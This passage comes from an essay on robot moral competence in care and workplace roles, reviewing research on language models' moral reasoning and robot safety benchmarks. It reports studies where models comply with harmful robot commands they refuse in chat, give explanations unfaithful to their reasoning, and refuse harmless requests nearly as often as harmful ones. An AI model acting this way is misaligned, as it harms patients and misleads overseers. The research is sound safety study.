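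Danaher is right to worry more about what robots hide than about the feelings they falsely display. A patient loses little if he wrongly believes that a robot is sad, but he could lose a great deal if it sounds sympathetic to get him to reveal things that it passes on to his insurer. But a false show of sorrow can also do harm, particularly if the robot's other behaviour doesn't match it.

Malle's warning about scripts suggests a way to tell whether a robot's sympathetic words are more than a script. If the robot says it is sorry whenever its microphone picks up a man's groan, and then carries on putting away the linen, its words are only a script. But if the same assessment of his pain that produces the words also makes the robot leave the linen and ring the doctor again, he can correctly take the words as a sign that his pain has changed what the robot will do.

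The robot could be even more honest by saying, "I can see you're in a lot of pain, and I'm staying here until the doctor answers." If the patient asks whether it really feels sorry, it should say that it is a machine and that nobody has good evidence that it feels anything. Most adults can then decide for themselves what its sympathy is worth, but a small child or a person with dementia may not be able to. Deception was central to Robert and Linda Sparrow's 2006 objection to robots in aged care.

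### Two nurses

Imagine two human nurses. One is warm, remembers the names of his patients' grandchildren and cries with their families, but he forgets one dose in fifty. The other feels nothing for her patients but never makes a medical or moral mistake. She tells the truth, notices when someone is frightened and sits with them for as long as they need, because that is the right thing to do.

A patient who needs a dangerous drug should choose a cold nurse with a good record over a warm nurse with a worse one. But patients rarely know a nurse's record, so they often go by warmth. This is reasonable with humans, because a nurse who feels for his patients has a motive to help them in situations his training didn't cover. Malle suggests that people most trust those who act well from settled character or reasoned choice, presumably because such people will keep acting well when circumstances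 change. But a warm voice costs a robot's manufacturer very little, so it is poor evidence that the robot has a similar motive or character.

Feelings can also lead a nurse to make the wrong decision. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a case from a preprint by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a chief physician orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse, who may be a human or a robot, knows that the drug isn't essential and refuses out of concern for the patient's autonomy. An unfeeling nurse could refuse as well as anyone. A compassionate nurse might also refuse, or he might give the drug because he can't bear to see the patient unwell.

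Patients seem able to trust the cold nurse, not just rely on her as they rely on a lift. She is honest with them when a lie would be easier, puts off other things for their sake, and would do the same if nobody checked. Baier contrasted good will with habit, fear and concern for profit, and none of those explains how this nurse behaves. If good will means being reliably moved by what is good for someone, the nurse has it, and a robot could too. She lacks good will if it means warm feelings, but then it is hard to see why her patients' trust would require it.

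But they might not want to marry her. When we depend on someone, we mostly want them to treat us well, including in situations that neither of us foresaw. When we love someone, we also want to matter to them, and we value their kindness partly as a sign that we do. If a man learned after thirty years that his wife had never felt anything for him, it would be a terrible loss, even if he couldn't name anything she should have done differently. If he learned the same about a nurse who looked after him in hospital, he might be a little hurt, but he would have no reason to think she had treated him badly. Semler leaves room for this distinction when she suggests that views about relationships may concern a different part of morality, in which consciousness is important.

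The police officer depends on his robot partner and the cancer patient on the robot nurse, but neither needs the robot's love. The widow's live-in companion is a harder case, because it talks with her all day and she may come to love it. She could be right to trust it to fetch her heart tablets and tell her the truth about them, but still be wrong to think it misses her when she is in hospital. A manufacturer that advertised it as a friend who loves her would encourage that mistake.

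## How morally competent present machines are

Premise 3 is that engineers can build as much moral competence into a robot as its role requires. Malle expected this to be slow. He wanted robots "raised, not programmed", meaning they would live among people, watch them, and learn from their instructions and blame. A robot nurse raised this way might wake many patients before it learned how much quiet matters on the ward at night.

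Engineers have since found a faster way to get norms into a machine. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. People argue, apologise and advise one another in writing, so a program can't predict their words well without picking up something about their norms. Malle had planned to start a robot with a small set of typical moral words, but a language model starts with nearly all of them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that until about mid-2022 it seemed fanciful that any AI system would show normative competence, his term for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He now thinks the best systems probably reason about morality better than the median human.

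But norms belong to particular communities, and a model trained on text about thousands of hospitals may have learned nothing about the one where it is used. The staff could write the ward's rules into the model's instructions, but people rarely write down the rules that everyone takes for granted. A robot would still have to learn those by being among people, in something like the way Malle imagined.

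Engineers connect language models to robots in several ways. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, SayCan, which gives the robot a fixed list of actions, such as "find an apple" and "go to the table", and uses the model to estimate how much each would help with the task. In other systems, the model writes a short program for the robot, or forms part of a larger model that turns camera images directly into movements. A model that can write a sensible paragraph about honesty may therefore also determine a robot's physical actions.

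### What a good answer proves

Recent studies found that many people prefer language models' moral advice to human advice, including that of the *New York Times* ethics column, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the philosopher Joshua May works. In a roadmap published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, including May, give three main reasons why good advice is not enough to prove moral competence.

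They call the first the facsimile problem. A language model has probably read the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so it may repeat a good answer without reasoning through the case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as imitating moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to write new questions that tempt a model into a familiar answer. For example, a tester could retell the morphine case but mention in passing that the syringe contains only salt water. A model that had merely recognised the dilemma would still warn about the patient's breathing.

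The second difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if she is about to walk into her own surprise party. The day of the week, by contrast, makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing such details one at a time to see whether a model's answers change when, and only when, they should.

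Models can fail this test badly. In one case the roadmap describes, researchers asked models the same questions in two formats, and some answers were directly opposed depending on whether the model had to choose from a list or reply briefly in its own words. This is a serious problem for robots, because an engineer has to choose the format in which a robot's software consults the model, and that choice shouldn't determine whether a patient gets morphine.

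Moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and Haas and colleagues think the world may eventually need an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) connects this problem with another, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them. A patient who asks a robot whether he is dying needs to know that it won't favour honesty at one time and comforting lies at another.

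May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The roadmap supports a weaker conclusion, that the usual tests can't establish whether current systems are morally competent.

### Picking out what matters

The usual tests are narrow. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75% compared these with a reference standard, such as the answers of a crowd or of experts. Only 48% asked for a justification. Almost all (96%) used cases fixed in advance, and Snoswell et al. judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the moral details themselves. Three papers tested whether a model notices when it needs more information before judging.

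A robot nurse would use the two neglected abilities, picking out relevant details and seeking missing information, all the time. It would have to notice the frightened patient, the unanswered phone and the dose among the curtains, the television and the smell of lunch, without a written description that mentions only what matters. It should also ask whether someone else has already given the patient a dose.

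In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and four colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 moral cases from published collections. For each case the model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a machine. Four of the six models beat the humans at identifying the relevant features, four beat them at naming missing information, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the tasks.

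For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time no model beat the public at identifying the relevant features, and three did significantly worse. Two also did worse at weighting the features. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at noticing missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks.

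The differences were moderate, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. They give each system a score β relative to the public, and the estimated chance that a judge prefers its answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o's score of 0.33 for identifying features in the first experiment means it would win about 58% of such comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst score in the second, −0.35, and would win about 41%. The researchers also entered only the best of several human answers to each case, so the human competition was stronger than "the public" suggests. Because the two experiments used different cases, something other than the buried details may explain part of the change.

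A larger test by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave a more encouraging result. They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then repeated the cases with distractions: an emotional story or an unrelated conversation before the case, or irrelevant details within it. A model that can identify the morally relevant features should give much the same list both times.

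The researchers turned each list into a long string of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the strings were. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller model did far worse, and some of its lists were no more alike than lists for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

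Stable lists aren't necessarily good ones, since a model that answered every case with "honesty, harm and fairness" would score perfectly, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. They also assume, based on earlier work, that models do well when there are no distractions. GPT-5.4, one of the eight models tested, also wrote the cases, and machine-written text may be easier for models to interpret than a real ward. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that good models lose track of what matters as soon as a case becomes untidy.

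Low scores on other tests may also partly reflect how researchers grade them. In MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 cases, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging a model's reasoning, and the best models met roughly 60 to 70% of them by weight. No human had taken the same test, so Lazar and a colleague questioned what that figure meant. They asked models to write the criteria instead, as the experts had done, and the models' work scored as high as 89%. When the researchers removed ambiguities from the experts' criteria, the models' original scores also improved. Lazar concludes that competence in judging single cases in text is "either solved or solvable". He is assessing his own laboratory's work, but the point about ambiguous criteria is good.

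### Giving the model a robot

Research on robots themselves is much less reassuring. Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated language models on tasks that a robot might perform around people, including rescue and help at home, and every model failed. The models labelled people untrustworthy if they were described as "mute", but not if they were described as "able-bodied". When users could phrase requests freely, models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual predation. These models are now old, and the researchers judged the models' outputs rather than watching robots carry them out. Even so, a robot that agrees to remove a disabled man's wheelchair when told to has missed a wrong that a child would notice.

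Newer results from medicine are not much better. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a test of 72 language models, each controlling a simulated medical robot. The researchers based 270 harmful instructions on the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of the instructions, and 17 of them complied with more than 80%. The average is a poor guide to how the best models behave, and a hospital could choose one of those. But a manufacturer can't assume that an off-the-shelf model will refuse harmful instructions.

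The format of a robot's commands may also be part of the cause. A robot's software usually needs commands in a strict, machine-readable format, and models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they have to write in such formats than when they write ordinary sentences. Tests of a model in conversation may therefore underestimate how often a robot running it would do harm.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried giving robots explicit rules. Isaac Asimov's stories made laws for robots famous, but roboticists asked about them in 2009 objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models remove this obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of the model's instructions. The researchers also built a collection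 of tests called ASIMOV for dangers that depend on what things are and what they are for, not just on whether the robot bumps into them.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines alignment as how often a model agrees with humans about whether something is safe. The researchers had a program revise constitutions, which raised alignment for one of them from 68.7% to 80.6%. This cut errors by more than a third, but the model was still wrong about one time in five, which would be unacceptable in a nurse.

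A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can judge how serious an injury might be, obey the limits of a particular robot's body, and notice a danger developing on video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models do worse with other kinds of input than with text. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, no model reasoned adequately about what a specific body can safely do, and the small models that fit inside a robot scored below the large ones that run in data centres. This gap matters because a robot that is about to drop someone can't always wait for a response from a data centre.

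Further training improved the results on ASIMOV-2.0, and Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the language model alone for safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from having the model reason about safety before it acts to ordinary collision-avoidance systems. In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics 2 with a new set of tests, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* objects that such tests check a model under test conditions but don't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular building.

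Even a perfect score on ASIMOV-2.0 would leave much of morality untested. The benchmark covers injuries, the physical limits of the robot and hazards shown on video. A robot could handle all of these correctly and still keep feeding a patient who has decided to stop eating.

### Knowing and doing

Snoswell and colleagues think the moral understanding of current language models far exceeds their moral behaviour. Lazar similarly separates analytical competence (knowing which actions the reasons support) from practical competence (being disposed to take those actions). Most of the encouraging results above concern analytical competence, and Kilov and colleagues warn against inferring practical competence from them.

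*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how models respond to the same instructions in conversation and when controlling a real two-armed robot or a simulated copy of it. One of the five instructions was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", when the other thing was a doll. The other four sounded harmless but could lead to danger. Models that refused an instruction in conversation complied with it when controlling the robot.

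There are two possible explanations. A model may fail to apply what it knows about harm when its output is a movement rather than a sentence. Or, as the researchers point out, it may not understand what is in front of it or what will happen next. The second explanation is plausible for the four instructions that sound harmless, since a model has to foresee the danger before it can object. It is less plausible for the stabbing, where the instruction itself hints fairly strongly at the danger. *SayDo* (2026) may help to separate the two, because it presents each task at several levels, from chat to operating a robot, with matched controls and instructions that don't name the hazard.

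Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, can have the same problem. *SayDo* cites research by Cartagena and Teixeira in which agents refused harmful requests in text but fulfilled them when they had tools.

These findings weaken Malle's best argument for premise 4, that a robot without greed, anger or fear would act on its moral judgement more reliably than people do. When a model condemns a stabbing in conversation and then picks up the knife, it fails because its training to refuse did not carry over from one setting to the other, not because it gave in to temptation. People don't normally fail this way, since someone who knows that stabbing is wrong still knows it when holding a knife.

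Engineers may be able to narrow the gap between how well models judge actions and how well they act. Recognising a good action is generally easier than producing one, so developers can use a model's judgements to train its behaviour, and Snoswell and colleagues regard the gap as an opportunity for this reason. Developers could also have a model check each action before the robot performs it, much as Scheutz's software checks each step of a plan against a list. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from Lazar's laboratory, mentions an early success of this kind from 2021, in which a model's moral knowledge reduced the immoral actions of game-playing agents by 39% without making them worse at their games. A robot would be harder to check, because someone or something has to describe its situation first. If the checker is told only that the robot is about to slice something on the table,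 it will probably approve.

### The five elements

Present machines can use a moral vocabulary. The models in Kilov and colleagues' experiments used moral words well enough for judges to prefer many of their answers to those of humans, and nothing in the research on robots suggests that vocabulary is the difficulty. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle's careful selection of verbs now looks unnecessary for giving machines a moral vocabulary, although it may still help researchers check whether a robot criticises people with suitable force.

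Machines have shown some competence with norms. Language models have learned many widely shared norms, but *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers mostly test which values a model favours, and seldom whether it can work out what those values require in practice. Models also have trouble telling when a rule deserves obedience. Lazar and colleagues asked models for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and compared this with requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with many requests of both kinds, while Claude and Gemini told them apart better. A robot that defers to every rule would add to the neglect on a ward where staff routinely ignore complaints about pain. None of these studies tested a robot that had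 learned the norms of a household or a ward by working there.

Machines have also partly demonstrated moral judgement. Models judge single cases in text about as well as people do, but a robot has to judge what it sees, and only 5 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used anything besides text. Lazar's group has labelled 190 clips of first-person video for this purpose but does not yet claim a definite result. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do. It also finds that models agree with people when people agree with one another, but reflect people's views much less well when people disagree. A carer often needs judgement most in these disputed cases.

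Judgements about different cases should also be consistent with each other. Lazar and colleagues took statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly better than the last (as if a treatment cured ten people, then a hundred). Models then chose repeatedly between these versions and an unrelated outcome. A coherent model should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for one that had not been through the later stages of training. This is a great improvement, but patients might reasonably want more coherence from a caretaker that makes decisions about their morphine.

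Present models also show some moral communication, since they can explain a decision fluently and refuse politely. But the robot nurse's explanation is useful to the doctor only if it reports why the robot acted, and Lazar notes that current models can easily justify any side of a question. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes research by Samway and colleagues on more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom a runaway tram will kill. Models appealed more often to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards, so at least some of those explanations probably did not describe how the model reached its answer. The ability to refuse is also much less useful to a patient if the robot loses it when it starts to move.

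Moral decision and action has not been demonstrated in robots. No study described here shows that a robot can work among people without supervision, notice what is morally at stake and reliably do what it would itself judge right, and the results of the closest tests are mostly failures. Premise 3 requires only the competence that a role needs, so this doesn't count against a lifting robot that chooses among a few approved movements while a nurse watches. For the same robot alone on the ward at night, or a companion robot whose owner has stopped taking her heart tablets, premise 3 is still a prediction. Lazar suspects that no fundamental obstacle prevents practical competence, and progress since 2022 gives that view some support, but a hospital can't rely on it when deciding this year whether to leave the ward without a night nurse.

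## Robots as partners

A robot partner works beside a competent adult who can catch many of its mistakes, so its role seems easier than that of a robot working alone at night on a hospital ward. The role becomes hard when that adult does something wrong. For example, a patrol robot might see its officer about to hit a man who has already surrendered. The robot would then have to weigh its loyalty to the officer against the norm he is about to break.

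### Refusing without fear

Malle expected robots to be good at refusing immoral orders because they need not fear rejection, and he thought human colleagues could cite a robot's refusal to justify their own. A robot could also criticise people without the anger that makes them defensive. The patrol robot could warn the officer through an earpiece before he strikes, and a classroom robot could quietly tell a teacher that she is about to humiliate a pupil.

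A fearless robot may still do as it is told. If its manufacturer is afraid of losing customers and trains it to please them, it might give in much as a timid employee does. Some language models that refused harmful instructions in conversation carried them out when controlling a robot, even without social pressure.

A quiet warning also works only if the officer listens. If he hits the man anyway, the robot has to decide whether to report him. Soldiers are reluctant to report members of their own unit, even for human rights violations, and may well reject a robot that does so. So Malle wanted such a robot to earn trust before declaring its duty to report.

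These steps may be in the wrong order. If soldiers come to trust a robot before they know it will report them, they may tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves, and when it declares its duty to report, the declaration will feel like a trap. It would be fairer for the robot to declare this duty on the first day, even if the soldiers took longer to trust it.

### Trust after a refusal

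In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. It told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the others that it first had to help somebody leave the building. It became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

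Average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who heard the explanation, but only to 6.21 among the others. On a longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, the two groups differed much less, with scores falling by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it.

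The explanation was also more polite than "I'm busy", so courtesy may account for part of the benefit. The players didn't know whether anyone really needed help to get out, so a robot that had invented the evacuation would presumably have regained just as much trust.

This robot refused only because something else was more urgent, and it soon came back to help. A robot that refuses an immoral order never carries it out, so the person who gave the order has less reason to forgive the robot.

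Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Its explanation repaired trust best when it blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. A robot that learned only which explanations restore trust might therefore learn to make excuses.

Trust is harder to restore when a robot fails repeatedly. The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) reports an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), summarising earlier research, adds that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after a simpler attempt to repair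 trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its abilities. After just two errors, people were less willing to give it tasks again. The researchers recommend that the robot also correct its error and show evidence that people can check.

People should lose trust in a robot that keeps making mistakes, but they may also lose trust in one that is right to refuse. Suppose a foreman tells a robot to skip the same inspection every Friday, and the robot rightly refuses each time. If he counts each refusal as a failure, he will trust the robot less each week. A competent robot has to refuse more often when its team behaves worse, so it may lose more trust. None of these experiments tested a robot that refused repeatedly and was right every time.

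An employer shouldn't choose robots by how much the staff trust them. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) compared several simulated teams. The team with an unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust, 73.2, and the lowest task success rate, 33.4%. The simulated workers followed rules that Kalluri had written, so the results are poor evidence about real workers, but they illustrate how a team could have high trust and still perform poorly.

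### How a robot can weaken a norm

A robot can do harm before it refuses an immoral order. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) identifies a problem in DIARC, the control software that Scheutz's laboratory had equipped with moral reasoning. When an order was ambiguous, the software asked for clarification before it checked whether the order was moral. If someone told a robot to punch Sean, it would ask which Sean, even if it would have refused to punch either of them.

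They tested the effect of such questions on 58 people, using videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper in a laboratory. Half the viewers saw a person tell Pepper to knock over a computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or the right one. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Before and after the exchange, everyone rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer. The ratings rose by about one standard deviation more among those who had heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over. These viewers also became more likely to think that Pepper itself considered it permissible.

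Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's order, rather than Pepper's question, may have changed people's minds. Viewers may also have reasonably concluded that the computers weren't important, which would not have weakened the norm against breaking valuable equipment.

A later experiment addresses the first of these doubts. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a video in which an office worker asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asked which of two boxes to steal. In the other, it said it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible and the robot more intelligent. The request was the same in both versions, so Pepper's reply must have made the difference, but nobody had rated the theft beforehand, so it is unclear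 whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or the question weakened it.

The refusal came from a revised version of the software, which checks each possible meaning of an order before it replies. If several meanings are permissible and feasible, the robot asks which one the person intended. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one, then starts work. If none is, it explains why not. For example, when someone says "get the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile for the robot to handle, it fetches the other and says why.

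Both experiments measured opinions just after a short video. A worker who hears a robot's questions every day for a year might be influenced much more, or might stop noticing them. The cash-box result slightly supports Malle's hope that a robot's refusals will encourage its human colleagues, but the people in that experiment didn't have to refuse anything themselves.

### Rebukes and advice

A robot also has to decide how sharply to refuse. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper answered each request with either a mild question or a rebuke. For the wallet, the question was "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her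 wallet?" and the rebuke was "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each person saw all four combinations of request and reply.

The rebuke clearly made Pepper less likeable only when the student had asked for a hint. Viewers found the mild question about the wallet too polite, but it didn't make Pepper less likeable, so the researchers advise designers to risk being too soft rather than too harsh. That is good advice if the aim is for people to like the robot. But "Are you sure?" is not quite a refusal, and a student who answers "yes" may expect Pepper to open the wallet.

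In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, Wen and Williams (2022) try to express mathematically how harsh a rebuke should be. In their simplest model, the value of a rebuke is its moral benefit minus its social cost. For each person who hears it, the moral benefit is |Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S_c|, where Sₐ is how serious the violation really is, Sᵢ is how serious that person thinks it is and S_c is how serious the rebuke makes it sound. If the true seriousness is 6 out of 10 and a listener thinks it is 2, a rebuke that conveys 6 has a benefit of 4. A rebuke that conveys 3 or 9 has a benefit of 1, because exaggerating reduces the benefit as much as understating by the same amount. The social cost for each listener is the embarrassment the rebuke causes, multiplied by how much the offender cares about that listener's opinion.

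The model adds up these results over everyone present. If all the listeners are alike, a rebuke that is worth giving in front of one person is worth even more in front of fifty, which is plainly wrong for most offences at work. Wen and Williams suggest that embarrassment grows more slowly as the audience gets larger. By itself, that correction would make the problem worse, because the robot would have even more reason to wait for a crowd. They also point out that victims may not want anyone to speak for them, and worry about robots that police norms.

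People may also give a robot's moral opinion less weight than a human's. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) had 555 people read about a repairman in a coal mine. He can save four miners on a runaway train by switching it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. He asks his assistant, who is either a human or a robot, what to do.

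Participants rated the assistant on the MDMT, a questionnaire that separates moral trust from performance trust. Although the human and the robot gave the same advice, moral trust averaged 4.55 out of 7 for the human and 3.66 for the robot. Performance trust did not differ overall. The robot also received more blame, especially for advising the repairman not to switch the train (5.26 out of 10, compared with 3.39 for the human). Starr and colleagues excluded from these figures the 38.9% of people in the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. The results fit Malle's view that a robot has to earn the standing to criticise, since a new robot colleague may start with less moral trust than a human who says the same thing.

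### The skipped safety check

A warehouse technician might clear a jam from a sorting machine and then, because the shift is running late, skip the emergency stop test required before anyone uses the machine again. She might ask the robot working with her to leave the skipped test out of the log. If the next shift takes a log without remarks to mean that everything is in order, the omission will mislead them as badly as a false record of the test would, even though it sounds milder.

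An obedient robot does as she asks, so she can rely on it tonight. But it would obey her supervisor too. Tomorrow he could ask it what really happened, or tell it to delete the entry showing that he had ordered her to hurry. Anyone can tell the robot to leave things out, so neither the employer nor her co-workers, who put their hands into the machine, can rely on the log.

A robot that always reports would message the safety manager as soon as it saw a worker skip a safety test. Everyone would know what to expect from it, and its log would accurately record what it saw. However, it would also report her if she had skipped the test because a colleague had done it two minutes earlier. Workers would soon find excuses to send the robot elsewhere in the building, and the employer might then know less about safety than before. If the safety manager had told her to skip the test, the report would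 go to the person who caused the problem.

A morally competent robot would tell her privately that the stop might not work, and offer to keep the machine off for the four minutes the test takes. If she agrees, there is nothing to report, because she has tested the stop before anyone needed it. If she refuses, the robot tells her that it will warn the people about to use the machine and record that she skipped the test. It also records that her supervisor was pressing her to hurry.

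The technician can trust this robot to tell her what it is going to do and to record the pressure on her as faithfully as her mistake, but not to cover for her. Her co-workers can trust it to care more about the safety of their hands than about her embarrassment. The employer can trust the log, provided it is willing to read entries that count against its own managers.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably prefer an interlock that keeps the machine off until somebody tests the stop. For this one check they would be right, since an interlock is cheaper and nobody can talk their way past it. But a company can't fit an interlock against some lapses, such as a tired colleague driving a forklift. A morally competent robot could tell dangerous lapses from harmless ones and tactfully give people a chance to correct them. The technician could exploit that discretion by inventing a colleague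 who has already done the test, so the robot would have to check her story before believing it.

### Loyalty to the person beside it

The robot belongs to the employer, so the technician may doubt that it could be loyal to her. Human colleagues can be loyal to each other even though the firm pays them, but a company doctor is a closer comparison. The firm pays her, but she can keep an employee's diagnosis from his manager because her profession and the law support her in doing so.

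Loyalty of this kind requires the robot to give the technician's interests some weight even when its owner would rather it didn't, but it doesn't require the robot to hide a danger to other people. Suppose her manager asks the robot what she says about him during breaks, or whether she is looking for another job. A loyal partner would decline to answer. A morally competent robot could recognise that she made these remarks in confidence and that they have nothing to do with safety, but this would do her little good if the manager could read its recordings or have the manufacturer change its software.

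The employer would therefore have to limit its own power over the robot. It could agree with the workers on what the robot may report and to whom, prevent managers from accessing anything else, and have an independent party check that the software follows the agreement. The robot could then be loyal to the technician within limits she knew in advance. Without such an agreement, she could still let it lift heavy parts, but she would be wise not to tell it anything she wouldn't tell her manager.

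## Robots as caretakers

A technician who doesn't trust the robot beside her can do the lifting herself and tell it nothing, but a man who can't get out of bed without help has to rely on a caretaker. Someone has to wash him, feed him and manage his medicine every day, and he may be unable to check that they do it properly or to complain if they don't.

### Tasks and relations

The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own moral quality. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* lists them as caring about (attentiveness), caring for (responsibility), care-giving (competence) and care-receiving (responsiveness). If an older man leaves his lunch untouched, an attentive carer notices and wonders whether he is ill. She takes responsibility by dealing with it herself rather than leaving it to the evening shift. She is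 competent if she finds out what is wrong and gets him something he can eat, and responsive if she then listens when he tells her that the food was not the problem.

Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, argues that machines turn attentiveness into sensing, responsibility into oversight, competence into optimisation and responsiveness into feedback, so the result resembles care but lacks moral engagement. This fairly describes a sensor that registers that a man's plate is still full. It is less obviously true of a robot with all of Malle's elements of moral competence, which would ask him why he hadn't eaten and change its plans when he answered. Responsibility is the most difficult phase of care for such a robot. It can take on the job of finding out what is wrong, but if it forgets him until morning, it can't answer for that as a nurse can.

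Van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, wanted engineers to consider the values involved in care from the start. Her method, care-centred value-sensitive design, has five components, which the slides *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design* list as the context, the practice, the people involved, the type of robot and how Tronto's moral elements appear. For example, washing a patient at home raises different problems from washing one on a ward, where a nurse draws a curtain round the bed for privacy. A robot that washes the patient perfectly but leaves the curtain open has given bad care. The method is well known but has hardly been tested. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that no known empirical study had followed it.

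*When Should We Use Care Robots* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of activity to separate the tasks in care from the relationships. People do a goal-directed activity, like driving to work, mainly for a result outside it, and a practice-oriented activity, like having a drink with friends, mainly for its own sake. Much care is both. Lifting a patient gets him into his wheelchair, but it also lets him learn whether he can trust the nurse, and lets her notice that he seems weaker than yesterday.

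A robot can sometimes take over a task without replacing the relationship between caregiver and patient. Nurses collect urine from children who are having chemotherapy, and the toxins in it can pass through the skin of a nurse who hasn't had time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", that would fetch the sample from the toilet only after a nurse had confirmed that she was there, and would then leave her to decide what to do with it. The nurse would avoid the toxins and still see the child. But the hospital would save little staff time, since she has to come anyway, and the robot would need almost no moral competence, because she makes the decisions.

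It is harder to decide whether robots or people should lift patients, because some patients regard lifting as mere transport and would rather have a machine do it, while others value the human contact. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would mostly let patients choose, though they accept that a nursing home can't meet every preference. They also warn that economic pressure could take the choice away. If a home has already dismissed the staff who did the lifting, a patient who prefers a person can no longer have one.

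### Six concerns

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, raise six concerns about robots in elder care: less human contact, objectification and loss of control, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and the question of when older people should control robots.

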